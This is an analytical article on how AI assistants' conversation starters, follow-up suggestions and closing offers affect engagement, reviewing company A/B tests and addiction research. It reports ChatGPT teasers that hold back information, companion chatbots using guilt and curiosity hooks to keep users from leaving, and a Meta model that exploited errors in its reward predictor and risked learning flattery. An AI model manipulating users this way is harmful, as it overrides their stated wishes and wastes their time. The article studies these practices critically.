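The click-through rate rose about 50 times as much as active days did, which suggests that many of the extra clicks replaced messages people would have typed anyway. Suppose one session in ten begins with a click on a starter, and users see as many starters as before. If every extra click began a session that would not otherwise have happened, 9.4% more clicks would raise total sessions by 0.94%. Sessions rose by 0.159%, so on these assumptions only about one in six of the extra clicks led to an additional session. ByteDance's true share of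 sessions that begin with a starter may be quite different, but it would have to be below 2% for all the extra clicks to have brought new sessions.

Replacing a typed message with a click may do harm if it changes what the person asks about. For example, someone might open the assistant to ask about a rash but click on a starter about cosplay instead. Counts of sessions and active days would miss this change, because the person has one session either way. If the person was going to ask about cosplay anyway, the starter only saved some typing.

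The test also cannot show the total effect of starters, because everyone in it had them. The reported 0.184% is IceBreaker's gain in active days over the old starters. If the old starters already raised active days by 2% compared with an empty text box, IceBreaker's total effect is a little under 2.2%. If they lowered active days by 1%, IceBreaker has recovered less than a fifth of the loss, and the company would do better to remove starters altogether.

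### What an average can hide

An average gain of half a day a year could be spread evenly across users or come from a few of them. If the new starters had no effect on 99% of users, the other 1% would need to increase their use by 18.4% to produce the average gain of 0.184%. People who began at five days a week would add about 48 days a year, bringing them to nearly six days a week. Dependence is more likely to be a problem for a small group like this than for the average user.

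The average could also combine gains and losses. If 3% of users increased their active days by 18.4% and 2% reduced theirs by 18.4%, the average increase would again be 0.184%. The gains can't all come from a tiny share of users, because a week has only seven days. Someone who already uses the assistant five days a week can increase their active days by at most 40%, so if everyone started at five, at least 0.46% of users must have increased their use. ByteDance's averages don't show which of these patterns occurred.

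A test at the phone maker OPPO found uneven effects. *InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that writes starters for Xiaobu, an OPPO phone assistant with more than 150 million monthly users. When someone opens Xiaobu, the system uses their past clicks, location and profile details to write five suggestions in under 180 milliseconds. Other software filters and ranks these suggestions, and the user sees at most three.

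During training, Shi and colleagues gave less weight to data from groups of users who click a lot, because those people supply so much of the data that the system might otherwise learn mainly from them. The weight for each group is

weight = σ(average click-through rate − group's click-through rate) + 0.5

where both rates are in percentage points and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the average rate is 1%, a group that clicks on 2% of suggestions gets a weight of 0.77, and a group that clicks on 0.5% gets 1.12.

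In a live test, this change raised the overall click-through rate by 5.7%. Almost all of the gain came from one group:

| Users | Click-through rate before | Click-through rate after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past rate above average | 2.01% | 2.03% | +1.0% |
| Past rate below average | 0.78% | 0.85% | +9.0% |
| Everyone | 1.06% | 1.12% | +5.7% |

The change for frequent clickers is small enough to be chance. People who had shown little interest in suggestions clicked more, though this gain was not visible in the average. That may be good news for anyone worried about heavy users, but the result covers only clicks, so we can't tell from it whether either group used Xiaobu on more days.

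Over a week, the complete InitGen system had a click-through rate of 1.61%, compared with 0.95% for the system it replaced, which used the same underlying language model with simpler training. Users also saw 17.9% more suggestions because more of them passed the filters, and total clicks nearly doubled, from 36,263 to 72,328. One of the improvements, daily retraining on recent clicks, raised the click-through rate by 20.1% in a separate test, and another, adding location and profile details, raised it by 11.6%.

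Even after the click rate rose by 69%, users clicked fewer than 2 of every 100 suggestions. Users saw three suggestions at each opening, so the new rate is about one click in every 21 openings, up from one in 35. Unclicked suggestions could still affect people, for example by giving them an idea that they type in later, but Shi and colleagues reported only how many suggestions users saw and clicked.

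### What a model learns from clicks

Developers use clicks to train suggestion systems as well as to judge them, much as social media companies rank posts by predicted engagement. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025), which describes a system for suggesting questions in a chat assistant, reports that training on clicks raised the click-through rate by more than 30% in relative terms. But clicks are an unreliable guide even to future clicks. In *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025), the click-through rate fell when the developers trained a model directly on which suggestions users had and hadn't clicked. It rose when they trained on click-through rates predicted by a second model, which smoothed out some of the randomness in the clicks.

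A harder problem is that people may click on suggestions that turn out badly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Edit Next*, came across this in the Qwen App, an assistant from the Chinese company Alibaba. After the app has made or edited an image, it shows three follow-up suggestions for changing it further. The existing system was a language model working from written instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested it against three successive versions of a trained one:

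- The first version learned from examples based on a table, which people had reviewed, of edits that sensibly follow one another.
- The second also learned from users' clicks. Because people may never notice the suggestions lower down, the researchers compared each clicked suggestion only with unclicked ones above it.
- The third added a check on whether each suggestion made sense for the image. "Remove the hat" is no use if nobody is wearing one, and neither is "make the hat red" if it is red already.

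The live test lasted 14 days. Each version went to 5% of the app's traffic, or millions of users, and each person kept the same version throughout. The last column of the table gives the share of suggestions that did not fit the image, which was measured in a separate check of stored conversations. The other columns show changes relative to the existing system.

| Version | Click-through rate | Rate of keeping the image | Turns per user | Suggestions that did not fit |
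|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | – | – | – | 8.6% |
| Trained on examples | +25.33% | +13.70% | +33.64% | 3.0% |
| Clicks added | +33.48% | +7.50% | +32.56% | 3.7% |
| Image check added | +32.70% | +16.32% | +39.90% | 0.9% |

The version trained on clicks without the image check got the most clicks, yet its users kept fewer of their edited images than users of the version trained only on examples. Had Zhang and colleagues looked only at clicks, they would have chosen the version with the worst results of the three on the measure closest to what people came for. (They tested each version statistically against the existing system and not against the other two, so the smaller gaps in the table deserve some caution.)

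Their other experiments help explain the difference. They built a model to predict which suggestion a user would click, then compared its rankings with experts' rankings. On pairs where the experts saw a clear difference in quality, the best version matched their ranking 56.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In ten out of ten pairs, the model also scored a suggestion higher when it was padded with adjectives that did not change the edit. When the researchers trained a system on this click score alone, it ended up offering essentially the same generic edit for almost every image.

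The rise of nearly 40% in turns, meaning the user's exchanges with the assistant, is far larger than any gain from IceBreaker, but the two tests measured different things. A follow-up suggestion reaches someone who is already editing a picture, when one more change takes only a click. A starter has to affect whether the person has a session at all. Follow-up suggestions could lengthen conversations a great deal without bringing people back on more days. Zhang and colleagues did not report active days, so we don't know whether that happened in their test.

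More turns can also be good or bad for the user. A person making a birthday card might try five backgrounds because the suggestions are fun, or because the first four came out wrong. Since the version with the most turns also had the highest rate of kept images, at least some of the extra editing was probably worthwhile. The researchers also monitored negative feedback and would not have launched a version that increased it. That check would catch annoying suggestions, but probably not the regret of someone who enjoyed every edit and later wished they had spent less time on it.

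### Why more variety in clicks need not mean broader use

*From Clicks to Preference* describes training on clicks as a "virtuous cycle", in which better suggestions produce better data for the next round. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Passive and Active*, consider the same loop harmful and describe clicks as "heavily dictated by what the system chooses to push". A system can learn only from clicks on starters it has shown, so popular ones get more exposure and more clicks, while unusual ones get no chance to be clicked. At ByteDance, where Wu, Liang and colleagues work, the most popular 1% of starters accounted for 70% of all the starters shown.

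To solve this, the researchers used messages that people typed themselves. Adding these directly to the training data made predictions worse, because typed messages look so different from polished starters. The researchers therefore trained one model to distinguish typed messages from starters, and another to represent both so that the first could not tell them apart. The resulting representations kept mostly what the person wanted, and not how they phrased it. Because two people rarely type exactly the same words, the researchers also grouped similar messages so that they could correct for the most common requests.

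In the live test, users saw 30.65% more distinct starters and clicked on 56.50% more distinct ones. The share of people who used starters rose by 0.54%, and active days rose by 0.04%. For someone active five days a week, that increase in active days is about one extra day in ten years. Wu and colleagues call an improvement of this size highly significant for a mature app with so many users, which is a judgement about its value to the business.

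The count of distinct starters covers all users together, so the jump doesn't show that each person found more uses for the assistant. Suppose an angler and a gardener both used to click on the same four general starters, about recipes, films, travel and exercise. The new system shows the angler four questions about fishing and the gardener four about roses, and they click on all of them. The number of distinct starters clicked has doubled from four to eight, while each person has gone from four subjects to one. The count could just as well have risen because each person tried more subjects than before. To measure breadth of use, the researchers would have had to count the kinds of task for each user separately.

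Meta uses the word "breadth" in yet another sense. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how the company improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These characters are not a suggestion feature, but the measures show clearly what a company may mean by engagement. For a test lasting one week, they are:

engagement breadth = the average, over all users, of (periods with any engagement ÷ periods in the week)

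engagement depth = total engagement ÷ number of users with any engagement

Suppose the periods are days and engagement means messages. Over one week, one person chats every day and sends 70 messages, another chats on one day and sends 2, and a third never chats. Breadth is (7/7 + 1/7 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 38%, and depth is 72 ÷ 2, or 36 messages. Someone who discusses the same football team with the same character every evening has the highest possible engagement breadth, although their range of uses is very narrow.

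Depth can also rise without anybody doing more. If the person who sent 2 messages stays away, depth rises from 36 to 70, because the average now includes only the heavy user. Breadth falls to 33%, so a company that watches both measures would notice.

Between August 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight new versions of the model behind its characters and compared each with the version before it in a seven-day A/B test. Seven increased both breadth and depth, by as much as 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. In one release, images that the model made unprompted, together with other improvements, raised breadth by 2.1%. These effects are much larger than those of IceBreaker, perhaps because a new model changes every reply, while a new starter changes only the opening. People who chat with characters for company may also respond differently from people who want help with a spreadsheet.

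Meta's one failure shows a risk of training on predicted approval. Before release, a model that predicts which replies people will find more engaging rated the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time. With real users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too far and exploited errors in the predictions. They also decided against training the characters directly on users' reactions. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery and thanks are common, so a model trained on those reactions could learn to flatter.

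Meta's goal was more engagement, so a better prediction would have fixed the failure as Meta saw it, but it would not have shown whether users wanted to engage more. Suppose one person opens an assistant on a Sunday because a starter reminds her to compare energy prices, and she saves £90. Another opens it that day after promising himself a weekend without it. Each adds one active day to the company's total, and none of these developers reported asking users whether they were glad of the extra use. The tests would also have missed any decline in both people's ability to compare prices for themselves, because nobody had to manage without the assistant.

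## Closing offers that prolong a conversation

Follow-up buttons let people continue a conversation with a click. With a closing offer, the assistant suggests the next request at the end of its answer, and the user can accept by typing "yes". Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a train from Leeds to Bristol that arrives by noon on Saturday. If the answer ends with "Shall I look for a train back that evening?", she only has to agree to continue. Without the offer, she would have to think of another request herself.

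She can also ignore the offer without having to close a window, which makes closing offers less intrusive than most pop-ups. But a closing offer reads like a question from a person, and some people may feel they ought to answer.

In October 2026, OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its coding assistant, that writes a suggested next message in the user's message box, so the user can continue without typing even "yes". The user presses Tab to accept the suggestion and can edit it before sending. The feature is on by default but can be turned off. Suggested messages that the user sends count towards their usage limit, just like messages they write themselves.

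### Useful next steps, missing answers and teasers

Offering to find a return train is a useful next step because the answer was already complete and the journey home is a separate matter. The same answer could have ended in worse ways. "Would you like to know whether it runs on Saturdays?" offers something the answer should have included, since she said she was travelling on Saturday. "There's one mistake people make with this ticket that can double the fare" is a teaser, and the mistake may not apply to her.

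One way to tell these offers apart is to imagine that the user can't reply. A good assistant would then drop the offer of a return train, check the Saturday timetable before answering, and either explain the ticket mistake or not mention it.

The test doesn't settle every case. If she had asked only how to get to Bristol, offering to compare fares might be more considerate than giving her a long table of them, especially on a phone. Whether an answer is incomplete depends on what the person wanted, and a researcher reading the conversation later may not know what that was.

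A company's records look the same whichever of these offers the user accepts. If an assistant splits one answer in half and the user says yes to the second half, the number of exchanges doubles, but the user learns the same thing a little later. When Alibaba's researchers found that suggestions lengthened image-editing sessions, they could at least check whether people kept more of the images. A conversation about trains leaves no similar sign of whether the extra exchange was worth having.

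### The complaints about ChatGPT

MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* (2026) describes a Reddit discussion of 7 March in which users compared the teasers they had received. One had asked about the wolf cut, a shaggy haircut. The answer ended with a mention of "one very specific mistake stylists make" that can ruin it, "especially for your hair type". Another user received an offer to reveal a "life changing hack".

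If stylists often make such a mistake, anyone about to book a haircut would want to know, so ChatGPT should have included the warning in its answer. If they don't, ChatGPT would have to invent a mistake once the user said yes. The user can't tell which is the case without replying, and may not be able to tell from ChatGPT's next answer either.

That same month, OpenAI adjusted one of its models to reduce "teaser-style phrasing". This confirms that the complaints described something real, but it doesn't show how common it was. The company's release notes from mid-August to the end of October 2026 list no further change to this wording.

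Ordinary offers continued after the adjustment, at least for some people. In *Serious Report*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's user forum, a high school teacher complained that a large share of answers from GPT-5.6, a later model, ended with two or three suggested next steps. The teacher had a settled way of planning lessons, and the suggestions often pulled the conversation away from it. When the teacher asked ChatGPT how to turn the suggestions off, its answer also ended with one. Neither repeated instructions in the settings nor switching to an older model stopped them.

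The teacher could see what was on offer, so these suggestions were not teasers. A company could remove every teaser and still leave this user just as annoyed. The teacher complained about being unable to reduce the suggestions, which is different from wanting to use ChatGPT less and failing to. In the post, the teacher asks for a reliable off switch, much like the one OpenAI later gave Codex users.

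Complaints like these are good evidence that a behaviour exists, but they don't reliably show how often it occurs or how most people feel about it. People who find the offers handy have little reason to post about them.

### What the benchmarks and interviews measured

Researchers have mostly studied this behaviour as a "dark pattern", a term from web design for features that steer people into doing things they did not intend, usually to the maker's benefit. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on 660 prompts written to provoke six such patterns, and used other language models to judge the replies. One pattern was "user retention", which the models showed in an average of 77% of replies to the relevant prompts. The rates ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Meta's Llama 3 70B.

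Those figures are weak evidence about closing offers. Kran and colleagues define user retention as trying to create a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is. A reply such as "I'll always be here for you, my friend" could therefore count even if it ended the conversation, while the wolf cut teaser probably would not, because it doesn't try to create a sense of friendship. The researchers also designed the prompts to elicit this behaviour, so the 77% figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. They collected one reply to each prompt, without a human user, so the benchmark cannot show whether anyone stayed longer. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't cover the assistants people use now.

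Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a closer match, "interaction padding", in *The Siren Song of LLMs*. They use the term for answers that prolong the conversation unnecessarily by being too long or containing too many follow-up questions. They interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29, most of them students or graduates in technical subjects. Each participant read 11 pairs of answers, with a dark pattern in one answer of each pair, and the interviewer asked whether anything in either answer felt manipulative or deceptive.

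Of the 34 participants, 19 objected to interaction padding, while 31 objected to an answer with product recommendations slipped in. One participant called the padded answer "pointless" and a waste of time, but others considered its length normal for a chatbot.

The padded answer was an overlong explanation of a simple programming bug, so the 19 people were objecting to its length, not to an offer at the end. We can't tell how they would have judged "Shall I fix the other file too?" The interviewer's question also invited suspicion, and in everyday use fewer people would probably wonder whether a long answer was manipulative. The 15 who saw no manipulation may have been right, because long answers often result from clumsy writing, though they waste the reader's time either way.

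### Answering a goodbye with a hook

The best experimental evidence on keeping people in a conversation comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets. The share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in some of the longest.

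The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, they had a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and then send a message like "I think I'll log off now". In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used some form of emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common form was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. The form most like ChatGPT's teasers was a hint at something the user would miss by leaving. Such hints made up 15.5% of the manipulative replies and followed about 58 of the 1,000 farewells on those five apps.

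To test whether such replies work, the researchers recruited 1,178 adults to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they built on GPT-4. They later excluded 17 people who failed a comprehension question. When the time was up, each person chose one of three farewells to send. Jessie replied with a plain goodbye or with one of five hooks, chosen at random. An "End Conversation" button then appeared, and participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

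The table gives averages for what people did after the reply. The last column is the average number of words divided by the average number of messages.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written | Words per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 | 10.8 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 | 4.8 |
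| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 | 10.1 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 | 10.7 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 | 10.6 |

Every hook kept people longer than the plain goodbye, and "one more thing" was the most effective by a wide margin. De Freitas and colleagues put the largest increase at 14 times, though the average message counts give a ratio closer to 16. These multiples are large because hardly anyone wrote anything after a plain goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective hook kept people for about 82 extra seconds and drew between three and four extra messages.

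The last column suggests that the curiosity hook worked the same way as a closing offer. People who received it sent the most messages, but their messages were only about half as long as those in the other groups. Many were replies like "Sure what is it?" Such a reply takes almost no effort, like answering "yes" to an offer, because the other side has already supplied the topic.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

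After the chat, participants rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. The researchers tested whether each feeling helped explain why people stayed longer, which requires both that the hook increased the feeling and that people who felt it more strongly stayed longer. For "one more thing", curiosity explained part of the increase in time, messages and words. For all five hooks, anger explained part of the increase in messages and words but not in time, which would fit people sending an angry reply and then leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increases.

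The finding about enjoyment matters because it counts against the obvious defence of such hooks, that people stay because they like it. However, it is weaker than the finding that the hooks work, because the researchers could randomly assign hooks but not feelings, which participants reported only after leaving. Someone who had asked "what is it?" might well conclude afterwards that they must have been curious. Curiosity and enjoyment may also be hard to separate. People who wanted to hear what came next may have expected to enjoy it, and when two feelings rise together, the estimated effect of one can include the effect of the other.

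Politeness also kept some people talking. In 250 conversations that continued after a hook, about 43% of people answered politely, and 75% said again that they wanted to leave. One person, after Jessie had grabbed their arm, suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST". Much of the extra engagement was therefore people trying to say goodbye again without being rude, though a company that counted messages would record it as success.

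The hooks may also drive people away in the longer run. In the final experiment, they made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, and the needy and coercive lines had the strongest effect. These were intentions, which people do not always act on.

### Why companions are an extreme case

A line such as "I exist solely for you" makes some sense in a companion app, which sells a continuing relationship, but it would be absurd at the end of a reply about train times. The hooks also came after the user had said they were leaving, which makes them an attempt to override a stated wish. An ordinary closing offer comes at the end of an answer, when the assistant doesn't know whether the user is about to leave. A user who accepts an offer to look up a return train may have been planning to do that next anyway.

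We can probably learn little about ChatGPT from the lines that depend on affection or guilt. The curiosity hook is more relevant because it did not depend on any attachment to Jessie, whom participants had met 15 minutes earlier, and it has nearly the same form as the wolf cut teaser. Teasers from a general assistant seem likely to draw extra replies too, though the size of the effect could be quite different. The participants were being paid and had said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and people with their own reason to leave would be harder to keep in the conversation.

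The audit also shows that a chatbot can avoid this behaviour. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used no emotional pressure in any of its 200 replies. It carried no advertising and was the only one of the six apps with no paid extras. De Freitas and colleagues link the other apps' behaviour to their income, which depends on keeping people engaged.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Chai carries advertising, but it used pressure less than half as often as Replika, which has no ads. On several of the apps, users create the characters, and the researchers picked popular ones. A character written as a jealous boyfriend may object to a goodbye regardless of what the company wants.

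### Who gains from another message

A general assistant's incentive to prolong a conversation depends on how the company is paid. If the company earns money from advertising, each further exchange is another chance to show an ad. The follow-up question can even be the ad. In their work on dark patterns, Shi and colleagues cite reports that search chatbots were testing "sponsored follow-up questions". A sponsored question could serve the advertiser even if a different one would be more useful to the person.

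A flat subscription gives a company weaker reasons to prolong a conversation. The company pays for the computing power behind every answer, so an exchange that leaves the subscriber no better off loses money unless it makes them more likely to renew. If the plan has a usage limit, pointless exchanges also bring the subscriber closer to it, and some will pay for a bigger allowance, while others will feel cheated.

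Teasers could also appear without anyone at the company wanting them. Shi and colleagues note that training on what people seem to prefer can produce manipulative habits that nobody designed. If the training favoured answers that people replied to, it would favour teasers, for the reasons shown in the Jessie experiment. Neither the complaints about ChatGPT nor OpenAI's adjustment shows which explanation is right for ChatGPT. The effect on the user is the same either way, but the remedy differs, because a company that had produced teasers by accident would be glad to remove them, while one that profited from them would have to give up that profit.

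### A longer conversation is not a habit

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *Worth the Wait?* that, across millions of logged ChatGPT replies, people sent another message after 17.6% of first replies but after 73.5% of later ones. Most conversations therefore end after the first answer, so a closing offer there could prolong the most conversations. But someone coaxed into a second exchange won't necessarily keep going as long as people who continue without coaxing, since those people usually have more to ask.

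The study is mainly about waiting time, and it shows that what keeps a conversation going may not bring people back. Chen and colleagues used records from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and compare the answers. Some answers were slow only because a model's provider was busy that day, so they could separate the effect of waiting from the effect of asking a hard question, which also takes longer to answer.

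Across 324,029 conversations, 23.1% of visitors asked a second question. When the first answers took twice as long as usual, that share fell by about 1.3 percentage points. Nearly all of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where people often waited a minute or more. But slower answers had no detectable effect on whether visitors returned on another day within a week.

Longer waits had no detectable effect on returns, but they could still cause a small drop. The estimate based on busy providers was a fall of 0.6 points each time the wait grew by a factor of about 2.7, with a margin of error of roughly one point either way. The simpler estimate, which uses all the variation in waiting time, is more precise and close to zero, while the same method shows a clear fall in second questions.

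This result may not apply to closing offers, since it concerns slow answers and most people visit compar:IA to test models, so they have little reason to come back regularly. Still, it is a reason not to treat a long conversation as a sign of habit. People may ask another question because it is easy at that moment, but whether they come back another day probably depends more on whether they need something then.

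It is harder to reach people who have left a conversation than to keep those who are still in it. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) describes Lita, a companion that the researchers built and ran for about a month in a Slack workspace with nine colleagues and one researcher's account. Lita could send messages without being asked. It drafted 57,038 possible messages but sent only 441, because a second check defaulted to silence in doubtful cases.

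Even after this filtering, only 22.4% of the unprompted messages drew a reply within an hour, compared with 72.6% of Lita's ordinary responses. Much of that gap must come from timing. An ordinary response reaches someone who has just written and is probably still looking at the screen, while an unprompted message may arrive during a meeting. Ikeda and Ishikawa did not assign messages at random, so the gap does not isolate the effect of a message being unprompted. Most of the nine had also not grown attached to Lita. Six described it as someone they didn't really know yet, and few thought they would miss talking to it, so people who loved their companion might reply far more often.

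A closing offer can lead to messages long after the conversation ends if it proposes a repeated task. If the answer about Bristol had ended with "Shall I check for cheaper fares every Monday?", the traveller could have arranged a weekly message just by saying yes. Since August 2026, even free users of ChatGPT have been able to keep up to three scheduled tasks running. In October, OpenAI also began letting its dots text some subscribers in the United States, so these messages can now appear alongside texts from friends and family. The traveller might come to rely on the Monday message and save money, or she might stop reading it after the second week, much as Lita's colleagues ignored most of what Lita sent them.

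## What recommender systems show about habit and self-control

In their tests of assistants, the companies counted clicks, messages and active days, but didn't ask users whether they wanted to use the assistant that much. Researchers have asked this about social media and video streaming, which depend on recommender systems, software that picks which posts or programmes to show each person. Both have long faced complaints that people stay longer than they mean to.

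### An experiment that separated habit from temptation

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means a person uses something more than they would have chosen in advance. Someone who takes up running and looks forward to it more each week has formed a habit but has no self-control problem.

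In spring 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The 1,933 people in the analysis began with an average of 153 minutes a day on these six. The researchers assigned two treatments at random, and some people received both:

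- The bonus paid people $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks.
- The limit tool let people set a daily time limit for each app. Nobody had to use it, but most people who did could not override a limit immediately.

The bonus is a test for habit because the payments can't directly explain an effect that continues after they end. During the payment period, the bonus group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a 39% reduction. The difference was still 19 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day over the three weeks after that.

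The limit tool tests for self-control problems, because people who are happy with their use have little reason to block their own access. About 89% of people set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had them in the last three weeks. Time on the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, although about half of that time went to other apps on the phone. People said they would give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Allcott and colleagues had guided them through setting limits that matched their own ideals, and expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

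The effects on wellbeing were small. The bonus raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The limit tool's gain of 0.04 could be due to chance. People mainly reported better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, cites a 2025 study in which five extra weeks off Facebook or Instagram improved a similar index by about 0.05.

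### How use today raises use tomorrow

Allcott and colleagues describe habit as a stock that use builds up and time wears down. In simplified form:

next period's habit = ρ × (this period's habit + this period's use)

use = a + λ × habit

Each period lasts three weeks, and use is in minutes a day. The number a is how much the person would use the apps without any habit, ρ is the share of habit and use that carries over to the next period, and λ is how strongly habit affects use. The researchers estimated ρ at 0.299 and λ at 1.15.

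Suppose a new feature adds 30 minutes a day to someone's use for three weeks, and the company then removes it. In the next three weeks:

extra habit = 0.299 × 30 ≈ 9.0

extra use = 1.15 × 9.0 ≈ 10.3 minutes a day

About a third of the increase remains after the feature ends. In the next period, the extra habit is 0.299 × (9.0 + 10.3) ≈ 5.8, and the extra use is about 6.6 minutes.

If the company keeps the feature, each period's habit adds to the next, and the total settles at

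30 ÷ (1 − λρ/(1 − ρ)) ≈ 59 minutes a day

So the effect of a permanent push roughly doubles in the long run. Allcott and colleagues used this doubling to reach their best-known estimate, that self-control problems cause 31% of use. The limit tool cut use by 24 minutes a day in its first three weeks, and the model doubles this to 48 minutes, which is 31% of the 153 minutes of daily use.

The measured fall of 16% is more reliable than the 31% estimate. The model predicts that the limit tool's effect would grow as people's habits faded, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to keep to their limits. The formula also reproduces the bonus's lasting effects only because the researchers chose ρ and λ to fit them. However, most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a share larger than 31%.

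### A welcome discovery or a self-control problem

Imagine two people who each start spending 20 more minutes a day on a recipe app because of its recommendations. One has discovered that she loves Korean cooking. The other scrolls through pictures of cakes in bed, long after he meant to be asleep. If the app stopped making recommendations, both might keep up some of the extra use for weeks, so a lasting rise cannot show which of them has a problem. Other observations are more helpful:

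| Observation | Welcome discovery | Self-control problem |
|---|---|---|
| Use stays higher after the feature has gone | Likely | Likely |
| The person would choose the feature in advance | Yes | No |
| The person sets a limit when offered one | Seldom | Often, if aware of the problem |
| Actual use compared with planned use | About the same | Higher |

The second row follows the distinction in Allcott and colleagues' brief between merely engaging features and addictive ones. People would want to allow themselves more of an engaging feature in future, but to restrict an addictive one.

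These signs can mislead. In the experiment, people who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their past use. Someone who doesn't see the problem won't set a limit. Others may set one to please the researchers, though this seems a less likely reason to keep it for weeks.

Participants again differed widely from the average. When asked about their overall phone use, 42% said it was about right. According to the model, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day to social media use for 22% of people, and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

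A product that people overuse can still do more good than harm. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in total. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

### Switching off autoplay and ranked feeds

Other experiments have changed the service itself. Netflix's autoplay starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) recruited 76 regular viewers in the United States and randomly assigned half to switch autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. It then compared each group's viewing records with that group's records from the previous six months.

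Compared with the control group, the group without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day, and their sessions were about 17 minutes shorter. Both groups watched more each day than before, perhaps because the study made them think about Netflix, but the group without autoplay increased by less. The result for sessions is easier to interpret because the control group's sessions stayed about the same length. With only 38 people in each group, the true effects could be quite different. The records also include time when Netflix was playing but no one was watching. Several participants said they fell asleep to it, so some of the reduction may have been in episodes that played while people slept.

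Switching off autoplay had no detectable effect on the time between sessions, much as slow answers on compar:IA had no detectable effect on return visits. After the study, about half of the group planned to turn autoplay back on, and a third planned to leave it off. The researchers did not measure wellbeing.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger experiment, run around the 2020 American election. The treatment was a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of Facebook's or Instagram's usual ranking. The study covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

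People with the usual feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, while those with the newest-first feed spent 37% more, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The newest-first feed therefore reduced time by about 21% (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Some of that time went to other platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, from Tech Policy Press, reports increases of about two hours on TikTok and nearly six on YouTube over the whole study.

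The new feed changed what people saw but did not noticeably change their political polarisation or knowledge over the three months. On Facebook, uncivil posts fell by 43%, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from a base of 2.6% of the feed.

People may have spent less time on the newest-first feed because ranking had tempted them to stay longer than they wanted, or because the newest-first feed was worse. Diners also leave earlier when a restaurant's food gets worse, but that doesn't mean the better food had undermined their self-control. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to ask people which feed they would choose for themselves in advance.

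Removing a feature may also not undo its effects. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* describes a newer experiment on X, formerly Twitter, whose researchers suspected that first exposure to a ranked feed permanently changes people's behaviour. If so, switching the ranking off later would reveal only part of its effect. The same could be true of assistants, since someone who learned from a conversation starter that the assistant can summarise email will still know it after the starter disappears.

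### Ranking for return visits at Pinterest

Pinterest is a service where people save images, called Pins, to their own collections. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, explain how the company changed its recommendations to bring people back. The existing system scored each Pin by adding up the predicted chances that the user would click on it, save it and so on, each multiplied by a weight. The researchers added one more term:

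new score = old score + w × chance that the user saves the Pin and revisits it

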